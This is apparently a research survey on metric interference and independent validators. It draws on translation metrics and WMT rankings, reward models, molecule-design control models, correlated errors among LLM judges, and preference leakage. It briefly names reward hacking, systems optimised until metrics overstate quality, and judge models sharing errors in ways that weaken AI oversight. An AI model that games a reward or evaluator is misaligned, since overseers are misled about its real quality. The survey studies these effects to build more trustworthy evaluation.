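| MetricX (lower is better) | 1.58 | 0.656 |
| XCOMET-XXL | 82.3 | 85.5 |
| CometKiwi23-XXL | 76.8 | 79.0 |
| COMET22 | 85.2 | 84.9 |
| BLEURT | 77.3 | 76.6 |
| chrF | 57.2 | 50.3 |

A developer who used MetricX to choose and reported XCOMET or CometKiwi would have announced a clear improvement. Scores were much worse on the lexical metrics and slightly worse on two of the neural ones. But lexical metrics also penalise good translations that use different words from the reference, so their lower scores don't prove that quality fell.

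For 400 texts in each of six language pairs, human raters marked every error in the translations and weighted it by severity. Choosing translations by a single metric generally gave no improvement over greedy decoding. In four cases, including MetricX for Chinese to English, the raters found the chosen translations significantly worse, although they had scored significantly better on other neural metrics.

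In one example, MetricX and XCOMET-XXL share an error. A customer asks whether an order has shipped, and the Chinese text replies that the seller said "not yet". Selecting with either metric produced the same translation, which says that the item was not in stock yet. Its MetricX error score was 0.259, against 0.659 for the greedy translation, and its XCOMET-XXL score was perfect. Its COMET22 and CometKiwi23-XXL scores were both lower than the greedy translation's.

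Earlier studies had found that people preferred translations chosen by a single metric. Kovacs and colleagues suggest that those gains came mostly from better fluency, which modern models achieve without help. Their raters even preferred greedy translations to the human references. The Gaussian model is consistent with this explanation. If the variance of quality among the samples is 0.25 instead of 1, with r = 0.5 and the other variances unchanged, raising M by 2 improves true quality by only 0.4, while the validator's score rises by 1.2. The baseline may matter too, because random samples are often worse than the output of a search for the most probable translation. MBR decoding could therefore pick a much better translation than the average sample without beating greedy decoding.

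The paper acknowledges the study's limits. Only one person rated each text, though the same person rated all its translations, and all the samples came from one model.

### Choosing by several metrics

Kovacs and colleagues got better translations by combining metrics. They ranked the 128 samples by each metric and output the one with the best average rank. The most successful combination included both neural and lexical metrics, and raters judged it significantly better than greedy decoding (p < 0.001). The difference would remain significant after correcting for the number of systems compared. But choosing by MetricX alone gave a better MetricX score than every combination, including the one raters liked best.

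The Gaussian model shows why combining metrics helps and why the benefit is limited. If k metrics have errors with a variance of 1 that correlate with each other at r, the error in their average has a variance of

r + (1 − r)/k

Picking the highest-scoring output from a pool of fixed size raises the score by a fixed number of standard deviations, so the true gain is proportional to var(q) divided by the standard deviation of the score. With var(q) = 1, five metrics with independent errors give 29% more true gain than one metric. If their errors correlate at 0.5, the improvement is 12%, and adding more such metrics cannot raise it above about 15%. Averaging ranks instead of scores also limits the effect of an enormous error in one metric, which can move a translation by at most 127 places.

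Combining metrics improves the translations but makes them harder to evaluate, since every metric in the combination has influenced the output. Kovacs and colleagues found that translations produced with combined metrics often scored well even on families of metrics excluded from the combination, but their human ratings show that even these scores can be misleading.

### Direct and indirect interference

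*Adding Chocolate to MINT* (Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues, 2025) calls the general problem metric interference, whether the optimised and reported metrics are the same or only related. Under interference, the output depends on the metric, so part of the score reflects the metric's influence. Interference is direct when the metric is used to choose among finished outputs, as in MBR decoding, and indirect when it is used to change the model's parameters, either by selecting training data or as a training signal.

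In the indirect form of this problem, a metric is used to select the training data and then to score the resulting model. To study this, researchers trained a small model to translate from English to Chinese on 80,000 examples from a pool of 10 million, chosen either at random or because a quality-estimation metric scored them highest. Each metric gave its best score to the model trained on its own selection. For example, CometKiwi scored that model at 72.99 and the one trained on MetricX's selection at 72.08. But the model trained on random examples scored only 67.79, and filtering also improved scores on most other metrics, including BLEU. Filtering therefore probably did improve the translations, but the differences between the filters are too small, and too closely tied to the metrics behind them, to show which was best.

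MBR decoding had a stronger effect. These are English-to-Chinese results for a translation model that chose among 20 samples:

| Translation chosen by | COMET | BLEURT | chrF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 87.22 | 72.89 | 43.23 |
| COMET | 88.38 | 72.55 | 39.75 |
| BLEURT | 87.06 | 74.33 | 38.91 |

In Chinese, COMET and BLEURT each rose when used to choose translations and fell slightly when the other was used, as independent checks might. In the other three language pairs, each rose when the other was used. Even in Chinese, the scores of individual translations showed that COMET gained somewhat from selection by BLEURT. When Pombal and colleagues compared a larger model with a smaller one, neither of which had used a metric, COMET and chrF usually rose or fell together. When they compared COMET-chosen translations with greedy ones, COMET was almost 2 points higher on average where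 chrF had not changed. Choosing by BLEURT also inflated COMET, though less. COMET's average fell only slightly in that case, while chrF's fell by more than 4 points, which would normally have come with a larger fall in COMET.

This comparison assumes that chrF is a neutral standard, but Pombal and colleagues note that lexical metrics may be biased against translations chosen by neural metrics. Their comparison of COMET with human scores is better evidence, and it showed a similar distortion.

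### A correction and its limits

Pombal and colleagues also tried to correct the inflated scores. Their method, MintAdjust, learns to predict COMET scores from other metrics. It is trained on translations from systems that did not use a metric to choose their output. It then predicts the affected system's COMET score, and this prediction replaces the real score.

They tested it on a system called Tower-v2, which had used COMET for MBR decoding at the 2024 Conference on Machine Translation (WMT). Automatic metrics had ranked Tower-v2 first in all 11 language pairs, but human raters had not. The test scored how closely each metric agreed with human raters, both on which of two systems was better and on how certain the difference was. A score of 1 means perfect agreement:

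| Metric | All comparisons with Tower-v2 | Comparisons with the best systems only |
|---|---|---|
| COMET | 0.8277 | 0.6775 |
| XCOMET | 0.8199 | 0.6476 |
| MetricX | 0.8219 | 0.6522 |
| MintAdjust | 0.8278 | 0.6846 |

Switching from COMET, the metric that had interfered, to another neural metric didn't help. MintAdjust beat COMET by 0.0001 across all comparisons and by 0.007 among the best systems. A later version reached 0.8656 by using only reference-based metrics and learning from more systems. It was the best of 18 versions scored on the same human ratings, so it would probably score lower on new data.

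The method also requires evaluators to know which metric interfered, and the metrics it relies on may be inflated too. If they all share an error with COMET, the prediction will contain it too. At best, the method recovers the score COMET would have given without interference, which still contains COMET's ordinary errors.

### How WMT changed its evaluation

The organisers of WMT's annual comparison of translation systems have gradually stopped trusting automatic rankings. *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues, 2025) warns that its automatic results may be biased towards systems that use quality estimation or MBR decoding, even though the ranking combines five metrics of three kinds, including two language-model judges.

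The human results justified the warning. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) reports that Shy-hunyuan-MT ranked first in the automatic evaluation for every language pair except one. Human raters ranked it lower in most of the pairs they judged. For English to Icelandic, they gave it 63.2 out of 100, compared with 77.6 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. For English to Japanese, they placed it between eighth and twelfth.

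Shy-hunyuan-MT's developers trained it with two metrics as rewards. One was XCOMET-XXL, a larger version of the XCOMET-XL metric used in the ranking. The other was a language-model judge that used the same kind of prompt as the ranking's judges but a different underlying model. The organisers say this training may explain the discrepancy. Pombal and colleagues had expected indirect interference to be weaker than direct interference, but whether the interference is direct may matter less than how hard a system optimises for the metric. Filtering uses each example's score once, whereas training on a reward can optimise for the same metric many thousands of times.

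The metrics overstated the system's lead, but the system was still strong. It was the best of the smaller open models in 10 language pairs, and raters could not distinguish it from the top system for English to Korean.

Optimisation does not explain every disagreement between metrics and raters. For English to Egyptian Arabic, raters scored Shy-hunyuan-MT at 3.2 and GPT-4.1 at 77.0, even though GPT-4.1 had a much worse automatic rank. Raters also gave several other systems with excellent automatic ranks scores below 4. The metrics probably did not measure something basic that mattered to the raters, such as whether a translation was in the Egyptian dialect.

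The automatic ranking also helped decide which systems the human raters saw, usually about 18 per language pair. A good system whose automatic scores were too low could therefore miss the human evaluation that would have corrected its ranking. For the 2026 comparison, WMT (2026) announced that people would evaluate every system except obviously broken ones, and that it would not publish a preliminary automatic ranking.

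Metrics can still influence the evaluation in less obvious ways. In WMT's 2026 metrics competition, any references will be machine translations that people have edited or software has selected and reviewed (WMT, 2026). If that software uses a metric, the references could give related metrics an advantage. Metrics have also begun to use MBR decoding internally. *Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding for Error Span Detection* (2025) applies it to a metric that marks errors in a translation, and lists reducing metric bias as future work.

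### Reward models and reserved evaluators

Developers of language models and image generators often train them to raise the score of a reward model, a network that predicts how good an output is. *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (Gehrmann, 2025) argues that reward models and evaluation metrics do the same job under different names. Fewer than 10% of the citations in either field go to the other, which Gehrmann thinks is why both keep running into the same problems, including reward hacking.

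In terms of the Gaussian model, M is the reward and W is the metric the developers report afterwards. The two may share errors because they were trained on similar human preferences, or because one was trained using the other. Gehrmann notes that developers commonly use metrics to generate training data for reward models. If they later report the same metric, they have indirectly tuned the system on it, even though it never appeared in the training objective. Kovacs and colleagues raise a similar concern about methods that train directly on human preferences, because the preference data resemble the data used to train the metrics.

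A common precaution is to reserve some evaluators for testing. Han, Liao and colleagues (2026) did this in *Manifold Drift in Flow Preference Optimization*. They trained the image generator Stable Diffusion 3.5-M on pairs of images where one showed the requested text more accurately. They then measured text accuracy and three metrics they had not trained for: GenEval, which checks whether the requested objects appear, and HPSv3 and UniReward, which are learned scores of image quality.

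| Model | Text accuracy | GenEval | HPSv3 | UniReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.59 | 0.63 | 8.68 | 3.03 |
| FlowDPO | 0.70 | 0.46 | 6.83 | 2.89 |
| RFT | 0.74 | 0.70 | 9.59 | 3.19 |
| ThermoDPO-weighted | 0.87 | 0.65 | 9.46 | 3.16 |

FlowDPO raises the preferred image's likelihood relative to the rejected one's. RFT trains only on the preferred images. ThermoDPO-weighted, the paper's own method, adds a penalty meant to keep images realistic. Text accuracy rose with all three, and only the reserved evaluators showed that FlowDPO had made the images worse in other ways.

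The paper's headline comparison partly loses this advantage because it averages the percentage gains on all four measures, including text accuracy. ThermoDPO-weighted comes out ahead on that average, with a gain of 16.0% against 13.1% for RFT. On the three reserved measures alone, RFT leads with an average gain of 9.0% against 5.5%. Someone who mainly wants legible text may still prefer ThermoDPO-weighted, but the results on the reserved measures don't support calling it the better method overall.

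The verdict on FlowDPO also depends on a setting that controls how strongly the prompt steers the image. The table uses the higher of two values. At the lower value, FlowDPO raised HPSv3 from 5.38 to 7.18 and UniReward from 2.78 to 2.97, while GenEval fell from 0.53 to 0.49. The paper reports this HPSv3 result as a 17% fall because it compares 7.18 with the untrained model's score at the higher value. That comparison is reasonable if users would always choose the better setting for the untrained model, but it does not isolate the effect of training.

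Shared errors cannot explain why FlowDPO's reserved scores fell, because they would have raised those scores along with text accuracy. RFT's gains on HPSv3 and UniReward may partly be the same gain measured twice if the two evaluators have similar biases. Language-model judges carry the same risk. Han and colleagues therefore also asked people to compare images. The raters generally preferred ThermoDPO-weighted for visual quality, but with only 30 prompts, a preference rate near 50% has a margin of error of about 18 percentage points.

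Reserving an evaluator works only as long as its scores don't influence development. If a team releases whichever version of its model has the highest reserved score, that score is inflated by the winner's curse, because picking the highest score favours versions that the evaluator happens to overrate. Chemists who design molecules by computer similarly keep a second predictor, called a control model, out of the design process.

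## Measuring whether a second model is an independent check

In computer-aided drug design, a search program proposes molecules and repeatedly alters them to raise a classifier's prediction of how likely each one is to act on a target protein. A control model can show whether the gains carry over, but the strength of that evidence depends on what the control model has in common with the classifier.

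### Three classifiers for one search

Renz, Van Rompaey and colleagues (2019), in *On Failure Modes of Molecule Generators and Optimizers*, used two control models that differed from the guiding classifier in different ways. They took three public datasets of molecules tested against a protein (JAK2, EGFR or DRD2) and split each in half, with the same proportion of active molecules in both halves. They then trained three classifiers on each dataset:

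- The optimisation classifier learned from the first half and guided the search.
- The model control learned from the same half but started from a different random seed.
- The data control learned from the second half.

Each classifier was a random forest, a collection of decision trees built with some randomness, and its score was the share of trees that voted "active".

The optimisation classifier and the model control differ only in their seeds, so if a molecule scores high on the first and low on the second, its high score comes from chance features of one particular forest. A gap between the optimisation classifier and the data control can also come from which molecules happened to land in the first half of the data. If a molecule scores 0.8 on the optimisation classifier, 0.6 on the model control and 0.4 on the data control, roughly half of the 0.4 gap between the first and last scores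 comes from the forest and half from the data.

Neither gap reveals mistakes that all three classifiers make. They all received the same kind of input, a list of 1,024 yes-or-no entries recording which small substructures a molecule contains. If that list omits whatever stops a molecule from binding, all three classifiers can wrongly give the molecule a high score.

The team ran three search methods ten times on each target. *An Empirical Critique of Molecular Generation Evaluation*, a summary of the study, reports that the optimisation score rose faster than both control scores for every target and method. The data control score lagged further behind than the model control score, and sometimes stalled or fell while the optimisation score kept rising. Renz and colleagues concluded that the searches were exploiting biases in the classifier, and advised stopping a search when the control scores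 stop rising.

### Disagreement before the search

That conclusion assumes that the classifiers would have agreed about ordinary molecules that scored equally high. To test this, Langevin, Vuilleumier and Bianciotto (2022), in *Explaining and avoiding failure modes in goal-directed generation of small molecules*, repeated the experiment after setting aside 10% of each dataset, which none of the classifiers saw. To get more high-scoring molecules, they added close chemical variants of the ones they had set aside. They didn't need to know whether the variants were active, because they were only comparing the classifiers' scores.

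The classifiers already disagreed on the molecules with the highest optimisation scores, where the data-control score differed from the optimisation score by about 0.3 on average in all three datasets. On EGFR, molecules with optimisation scores between 0.5 and 0.6 had data-control scores below 0.2. The small datasets probably explain much of this disagreement. The EGFR data contained only 40 active molecules, so each classifier was trained on about 18 of them. A second classifier will usually score the top molecules lower because of the winner's curse, even when no search has been run.

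Langevin and colleagues then worked out how far the control scores should fall behind if the search had done nothing worse than find high-scoring molecules of the ordinary kind:

1. Divide the range of optimisation scores into 25 bands, and record the control scores of the ordinary molecules in each band.
2. At a given point in the search, take the optimisation score of each designed molecule and draw ten control scores at random from the matching band.
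3. Find the range that contains 95% of these draws.
4. Check whether the actual control scores fall below that range.

A gap between the optimisation and control scores of optimised outputs means little until somebody has measured the usual gap, at the same optimisation score, on outputs that nobody optimised. Suppose ordinary molecules with an optimisation score of 0.55 average 0.18 on the control, a gap of 0.37. If designed molecules with the same optimisation score average 0.16 on the control, their gap is 0.39, but only 0.02 of it needs explaining. If they average 0.05, their gap is 0.50, and 0.13 of it needs explaining.

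In the repeated experiment, the control scores never fell below the expected range. Renz and colleagues had also found that designed molecules resembled the first half of the data more than the second. This may not be evidence of exploitation on EGFR and DRD2, where the ordinary molecules with the highest optimisation scores also showed a strong bias toward the first half.

This removes the proof of exploitation without showing that none took place, as Langevin and colleagues acknowledge. Their test was also lenient, because it compared average control scores with a range meant for individual molecules. If individual scores usually lie between 0 and 0.5, an average of 0.05 over hundreds of designed molecules would pass, even though chance would hardly ever produce an average that low. A stricter test would compare the average control scores with a range meant for averages. Designed molecules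 that score higher than any ordinary molecule also have no baseline.

Langevin and colleagues next ran the same searches in two settings where the classifiers agreed from the start. For a new target, ALDH1, they paired similar molecules and put one from each pair in each half of the data. For JAK2, they used larger forests whose trees could no longer isolate single molecules. The optimisation and control scores stayed close throughout the search. This supports their explanation, but they had also changed the starting point from a random sample of a large database to the molecules they had set aside. The JAK2 result could therefore be due to better classifiers, a better starting point, or both.

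After the correction, some of the designed molecules were still chemically implausible even when all three scores agreed. They had repeated nitrogen-rich rings or long chains containing sulphur–sulphur bonds. The controls could not detect this because they predicted the same property from the same inputs.

### Two judges with the same mistakes

Developers often use one language model to judge another's answers. Choosing a judge from a different company doesn't guarantee an independent check, because models from different companies are trained on much of the same text and can accept the same plausible wrong answer.

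Suppose two judges each mark answers as right or wrong, and each is correct 80% of the time. If their errors are independent, both are wrong on 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of items. If they make exactly the same errors, both are wrong on 20%. In general, for error rates p₁ and p₂ and a correlation ρ (rho) between the errors,

both wrong = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

which here is 0.04 + 0.16ρ. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use this formula to separate the part due to error rates from the part due to correlation. These are three possible cases for the two judges:

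| Correlation of errors | Both wrong | Judges agree | Share of agreed verdicts that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4% | 68% | 5.9% |
| 0.5 | 12% | 84% | 14.3% |
| 1 | 20% | 100% | 20% |

The judges agree most often in the last case, where the second judge adds nothing. A high agreement rate is therefore a poor reason to trust a pair of judges. A better measure is error consistency, which subtracts the agreement that their accuracies alone would produce:

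error consistency = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Expected agreement is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.68, so error consistency is 0, 0.5 and 1 in the three cases.

Error consistency counts two models as agreeing when both get a multiple-choice question wrong, even if they choose different wrong answers. Goel, Strüber and colleagues therefore proposed a version called CAPA in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025). It counts only matching answers as agreement and uses the probabilities that the models give to each option. Suppose two fully confident models with 80% accuracy are both wrong on 12% of four-option questions. Under CAPA, the agreement expected by chance is 0.64 + 0.04/3, or 0.653. CAPA is 0.54 if their wrong answers always match and 0.19 if they never do, while error consistency is 0.5 in both cases.

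Goel and colleagues had nine judges mark free-text answers from 39 models without seeing the correct answers. They measured the similarity between judges and models on multiple-choice versions of the same questions. Judges gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84. Much of this came from accuracy, since better models also tend to resemble good judges. With accuracy held fixed, the correlations were between 0.35 and 0.65. But accuracy was also measured on the multiple-choice versions, so some of the remaining correlation could reflect real differences in the free-text answers.

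When two models both get a question wrong, they often choose the same wrong answer. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured this on two leaderboards. Among 71 models on one, pairs gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong options at random. Among 349 models on the other, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more, but so did more accurate models that shared neither. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that, on a newer test, models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

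Mistakes in the answer key may account for some of this agreement. If the key is wrong, two models that both give the true answer count as sharing an error. More accurate models make fewer real errors, so a larger share of their apparent errors would come from mistakes in the key. Checking a sample of the shared errors by hand would show roughly how many do.

Kim and colleagues also used one model, the judge, as the answer key for grading the others. This inflated the scores of models less accurate than the judge, especially those from the same company, and lowered the scores of more accurate ones. In the table above, the second judge's true accuracy is always 80%, but it would score 68%, 84% or 100% if the first judge's verdicts served as the key.

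Adding more judges helps only a little. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven developers whether one sentence implied another, contradicted it or did neither, and compared their answers with the majority of 100 human annotators. The errors of any two judges had an average correlation of 0.39, which makes the nine worth

9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39) = 2.2 independent votes

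With that correlation, a panel of any size would be equivalent to at most about 2.6 independent judges. The panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge. Even when all nine agreed, they were wrong on 9% of items.

Judges could fail together because the same questions are hard for all of them, even if they have nothing else in common. Kohli simulated judges that voted independently within each of three levels of difficulty, and found that difficulty explained only 7% of the panel's shortfall. With ten levels, it explained 13.5%. But Kohli measured difficulty by how much the human annotators disagreed, which may not capture what is hard for a language model.

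Choosing a judge from another model family is not a reliable fix either. Gorbett and colleagues compared pairs of 15 open models, using probes to read each model's verdicts on true and false claims from its internal activations. With one type of probe, the error correlation was 0.36 for pairs within a family and 0.26 for pairs from different families, but the share of false claims that both models accepted was only slightly lower across families, at 8.9% compared with 9.8%. With another type of probe, that share was higher across families, at 8.9% compared with 8.4%. In the 80% example, the same drop in correlation would cut joint errors from 9.8% to 8.2%, but if the judge from the other family were right only 75% of the time, joint errors would be 9.5%.

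All of these measures require knowing the correct answers. Without them, researchers can still prove that two judges share some errors by asking both about a claim and its opposite. If both judges accept "sixty-one is larger than seventy-two" and "sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two", they have both accepted the same false claim. Counting such cases gives a minimum for how often both accept a false claim. The count misses shared errors where either judge rejects the true claim, so a count of zero doesn't show that the judges are independent.

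### Judges related to the training data

A judge can also be related to a model through the model's training data. Developers often train a small "student" model on answers written by a larger one. If the larger model, or a relative of it, then judges the student, it may reward style and format that the student copied. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Leakage*, named this problem and described three kinds of relationship between the judge and the model that wrote the training answers: they can be the same model, one can descend from the other, or they can belong to the same family.

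To measure the effect, they had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 each answer the same 30,000 prompts, and trained a separate copy of a student model on each set of answers. Two students then competed, with each of their two "teachers" judging every contest. Suppose each teacher gives its own student 60% of the wins, so that each student gets 60% from one judge and 40% from the other. The average is 50%, and each teacher exceeds it by a fifth, so the preference leakage score is 20%. These are the average scores on two benchmarks:

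| Teachers and judges | Mistral-7B students | Qwen-2.5-14B students |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini | 23.6% | 27.9% |
| Llama and Gemini | 16.4% | 21.9% |
| GPT-4o and Llama | −0.1% | 1.7% |

The score measures only how far the two judges differ, so the last row does not show that GPT-4o and Llama are unbiased. If both favor the same habits, they will give each student about the same share of wins, and the score will be near zero however biased they are. A developer who trained on GPT-4o's answers and switched to Llama as the judge might therefore gain little independence. The large scores show that the judges favor their own students, but human ratings would be needed to tell which judge was more accurate.

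### Keeping reward, judge and human ratings apart

*PsyEvo* (Yan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) separates training scores from evaluation scores for a counselling agent that keeps learning while it talks to simulated clients. Qwen3-32B, the agent's underlying model, compares possible replies, and its preferences are used to train the agent. A reward based on the client's reactions adjusts which counselling skills the agent chooses. A different model, Gemini-3-Flash, scores the finished transcripts, but the agent does not learn from these scores. Three psychology experts also rated a sample of sessions without knowing which system had produced them.

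Across 1,468 sessions with 100 clients, the rank correlations between Qwen's and Gemini's scores ranged from 0.48 to 0.63 on four measures. A separate audit of 75 sessions with 40 clients compared the training signals with Gemini's score for general counselling quality. The correlation with that score was 0.56 for the client-based reward (0.48 by rank) and 0.18 for an internal checklist (0.16 by rank).

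Yan and colleagues warn against correlating a composite reward with one of its own components, a case of mathematical coupling. Their end-of-session reward, for example, includes a score for the alliance between client and counsellor. The comparison with Gemini avoids this direct overlap, but Gemini's quality score also includes a measure of alliance, so similar questionnaires may account for some of the 0.56.

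Qwen and Gemini may still overrate the same sessions. The human experts' ratings could help detect this, but the audit compares only automatic scores with one another. The experts' agreement on individual qualities such as empathy was also poor, between 0.04 and 0.35 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, though the average of their overall ratings was more reliable.

The audit also lacks the kind of baseline that Langevin and colleagues measured for molecules. The study ran the unadapted Qwen3-32B on the same benchmark, so both judges could score those sessions to show how Gemini's scores normally relate to Qwen's. If the trained agent's Gemini scores fell short of what its Qwen scores predicted, the agent would probably have learned behavior that raises Qwen's scores without raising Gemini's.

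## How to choose and test an independent validator

Psychologists were choosing validators, which they call criteria, long before machine-learning researchers were. *Criterion Theory and Development* (2024), a teaching note from the Society for Industrial and Organizational Psychology (SIOP), gives an example of a flawed criterion. A company checks a reasoning test against supervisors' ratings of how well employees make decisions. If a supervisor already knows that an employee got a top score on the test, that knowledge may affect the rating as much as the employee's real ability does.

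Psychologists call this criterion contamination. The National Research Council's *Performance Assessment for the Workplace* (1991) defines it as the influence on a criterion of factors outside what it should measure. In the counterpart problem, criterion deficiency, the criterion leaves out something important. Contamination is most serious when the irrelevant factors also correlate with the predictor. In machine learning, such a factor is often the training objective, which shapes both the diagnostic and the validator.

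Li, Hussain and colleagues (2025), in *"Mirror" Large Language Model Evaluations of Depression are Criterion Contaminated*, measured how much difference contamination can make. They gave 110 people two interviews, one about their life history and one that went through the symptoms of depression and produced a score. GPT-4 Turbo estimated this score from the transcript of each interview. Its estimates correlated with the score at 0.90 when it read the symptom interview and at 0.57 when it read the life history. The correlations with a questionnaire that participants had filled in separately were 0.53 for the symptom interview and 0.55 for the life history.

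Most of the symptom interview's advantage therefore came from reading the same answers that had produced the score. The interview kept a small lead on the questionnaire by rank correlation (0.61 against 0.55). Li and colleagues conclude that the 0.90 is evidence of reliability, because a model can score an interview much as a clinician does. They also conclude that validity requires a separate source of language.

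### Convergent and discriminant validity

Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, defined reliability as agreement between very similar methods of measuring the same property, and validity as agreement between very different ones. They required two kinds of evidence for a new measure. Convergent validity means that it agrees with measures of the same property that use different methods. Discriminant validity means that it does not agree too closely with measures of other properties. To check both, a researcher measures several properties by several methods and compares all the correlations.

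One of their examples used 1934 data on schoolchildren's personalities. Peer ratings of courtesy correlated at 0.74 with peer ratings of honesty, but at only 0.13 with courtesy as measured by a word-association test. The word test was unreliable, but correcting for unreliability in both measures raises the 0.13 only to about 0.27. Someone who saw only the 0.74 might have concluded that polite children are honest, when much of the correlation probably came from having the same peers rate both traits.

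Desai, Truong and colleagues applied this reasoning to AI in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026). They ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, dropped eight benchmarks that were too easy or had formatting problems, and compared how the rest ranked the models. Among benchmarks of reasoning, comprehension and refusal, a shared scoring format predicted similar rankings better than a shared concept did (regression coefficients of 0.28 and 0.14). When they grouped formats only by whether a language-model judge did the scoring, the coefficient for format rose to 0.53 and the one for concept fell slightly below zero.

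They also found that accuracy on BBQ, a benchmark for social bias, correlated more strongly with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks. The average correlation was 0.15 higher in absolute value, with a 95% interval from 0.07 to 0.23. In one BBQ question, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model must say who is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell, but a model may answer "John" because it is biased or because it reasons badly.

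BBQ may still measure bias. Desai and colleagues did not remove the effect of general ability, which can make many benchmarks correlate, and different bias benchmarks may measure different kinds of bias. But BBQ accuracy is weak evidence by itself, and companies often report no other bias result for a new model.

### An invented diagnostic

The six steps below apply these ideas to a diagnostic computed from a trained model. Suppose a team has trained a network to name the animal in a photograph. It wants to find ambiguous photographs, and proposes an "ambiguity score":

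ambiguity score = (1 − p) × size of the network's last internal state

Here p is the probability the network gives to the photograph's label. Across 1,000 photographs kept out of training, the score correlates with the loss at 0.98. The team argues that this correlation shows the score works, because ambiguous photographs should be hard for the network.

### Step 1: State the claim and what would count against it

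The team first defines the key term in the claim it wants to publish and decides what result would refute the claim. It defines ambiguity as disagreement among careful people about which animal a photograph shows. The claim fails if, among photographs with the same loss, the ones people disagree about score no higher than the ones they agree on.

The condition has to separate the target property from the most likely alternative. Lee and colleagues describe a toy translation dataset in which every doctor is male and every man is a doctor. A neuron that responds to these people might detect the profession or the gender, and telling which would require an example from outside the dataset, such as a sentence about a man with another job. Similarly, the ambiguity score might instead measure the network's error, which can also be high for a clear photograph that shows a white tiger or has the wrong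 label.

A strict-sounding failure condition can be useless. For example, the team could promise to drop the score if its correlation with the loss fell below 0.5, but the formula makes a correlation that low very unlikely, however badly the score measures ambiguity.

### Step 2: List everything that shaped the model and the diagnostic

The team needs its training code, its data records and its notes on abandoned versions. From these it draws up a list:

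- The training loss was cross-entropy, with a weight-decay penalty.
- A filter removed photographs that an older classifier had found confusing.
- Training stopped when the loss on the 1,000 photographs stopped falling.
- An AI judge suggested labels, and the original annotators confirmed or changed them.
- The team tried four versions of the score and kept the one that correlated best with the loss.

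The last item is the easiest to miss, because code repositories are a better record of how a model was trained than of why a researcher preferred one diagnostic. The list will also be incomplete if the team started from a network someone else trained.

### Step 3: Trace the paths to each validator

For each candidate validator, the team looks for ways an item on the list could influence both the validator and the score. The team hopes to find a path that runs through ambiguity. Any other path can make the validator and the score agree even without ambiguity.

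The score and the loss are closely linked because both depend on p. The loss on a photograph is −log p, and the score contains 1 − p. If p is 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3 for three photographs, the losses are 0.11, 0.51 and 1.20. With internal states of size 1, the scores are 0.1, 0.4 and 0.7. The losses and scores correlate at 0.99, regardless of why the network was uncertain.

The table ranks other validators roughly from most to least overlap with the training objective:

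| Validator | Example for the ambiguity score | What it shares | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same formula | Loss on each photograph | The probability p | Agreement is built in |
| Same data | Training time needed to learn each photograph | Photographs and labels | Wrong labels and rare animals affect both |
| Same model family | Doubts of a related network | Design and often training data | It can repeat the same mistakes |
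| Separate human labels | Disagreement among 20 new annotators | Little, if they see no model output | People are costly and can share a misunderstanding |
| Planted ground truth | Blends of two animals in known proportions | Possibly the assumptions behind the score | Blends may differ from naturally ambiguous photographs |
| Interventions with predicted effects | Edits that should or should not confuse people | The network under test | An edit may change more than intended |
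| Physical measurement | Distance from camera to animal | Usually nothing | It covers only one cause of ambiguity |

The order reflects how much the validators share with the objective, not their overall quality. Camera distance has no link to the loss formula, but it is a deficient criterion because a nearby animal can be ambiguous too. Direct measurements can also be noisy. When Marines repeated a live-fire rifle test, their two sets of scores correlated at only 0.45, according to the National Research Council.

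A different kind of model may still make the same mistakes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language-model judges with decision models, a cheaper and faster kind of judge. The language models repeated nearly all of one decision model's confident errors. Because of such shared errors, Kim and colleagues advise checking a judge's error rate against ground truth separately for each model it grades.

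Human labels can also be contaminated. The original annotators in the example saw the AI judge's suggestions, so the team needs new annotators who see only the photographs.

How well an intervention tests a claim depends on what researchers predicted beforehand, because an effect that nobody predicted can fit too many explanations. Lee and colleagues point out that changing a supposed feature inside a model often affects several behaviours, or works on some inputs and fails on similar ones.

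### Step 4: Score null baselines

The team now repeats its whole procedure on versions in which ambiguity cannot explain the agreement, and reports the margin over each one:

| Version | Correlation with the loss | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.98 | |
| Random weights | 0.30 | 0.68 |
| Early layers frozen at random values | 0.97 | 0.01 |
| Trained on shuffled labels | 0.97 | 0.01 |
| Photographs with scrambled pixels | 0.96 | 0.02 |

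The margin of 0.68 over the random-weight baseline is misleading on its own. An untrained network gives every animal about the same probability, so the size of the internal state dominates the score and weakens its correlation with the loss. The shuffled labels are a better null for this claim because they have nothing to do with what the photographs show, so ambiguity cannot explain why some photographs have a higher loss. The correlation with these labels is still 0.97. Like the partly frozen sparse autoencoders described earlier, a network with frozen early layers isn't a pure null, because it may still learn something about ambiguity.

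Different nulls rule out different explanations for a result. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) uses two to test whether a direction in a model's activations affects its output. One is a random direction with the same statistical spread as the activations, which shows whether any typical direction would have the effect. The other is a direction fitted to shuffled labels, which shows whether the fitting procedure alone would produce it. The paper also reports a check that shuffling had not left the fit with less usable information, since that would weaken the null and make the real result look better.

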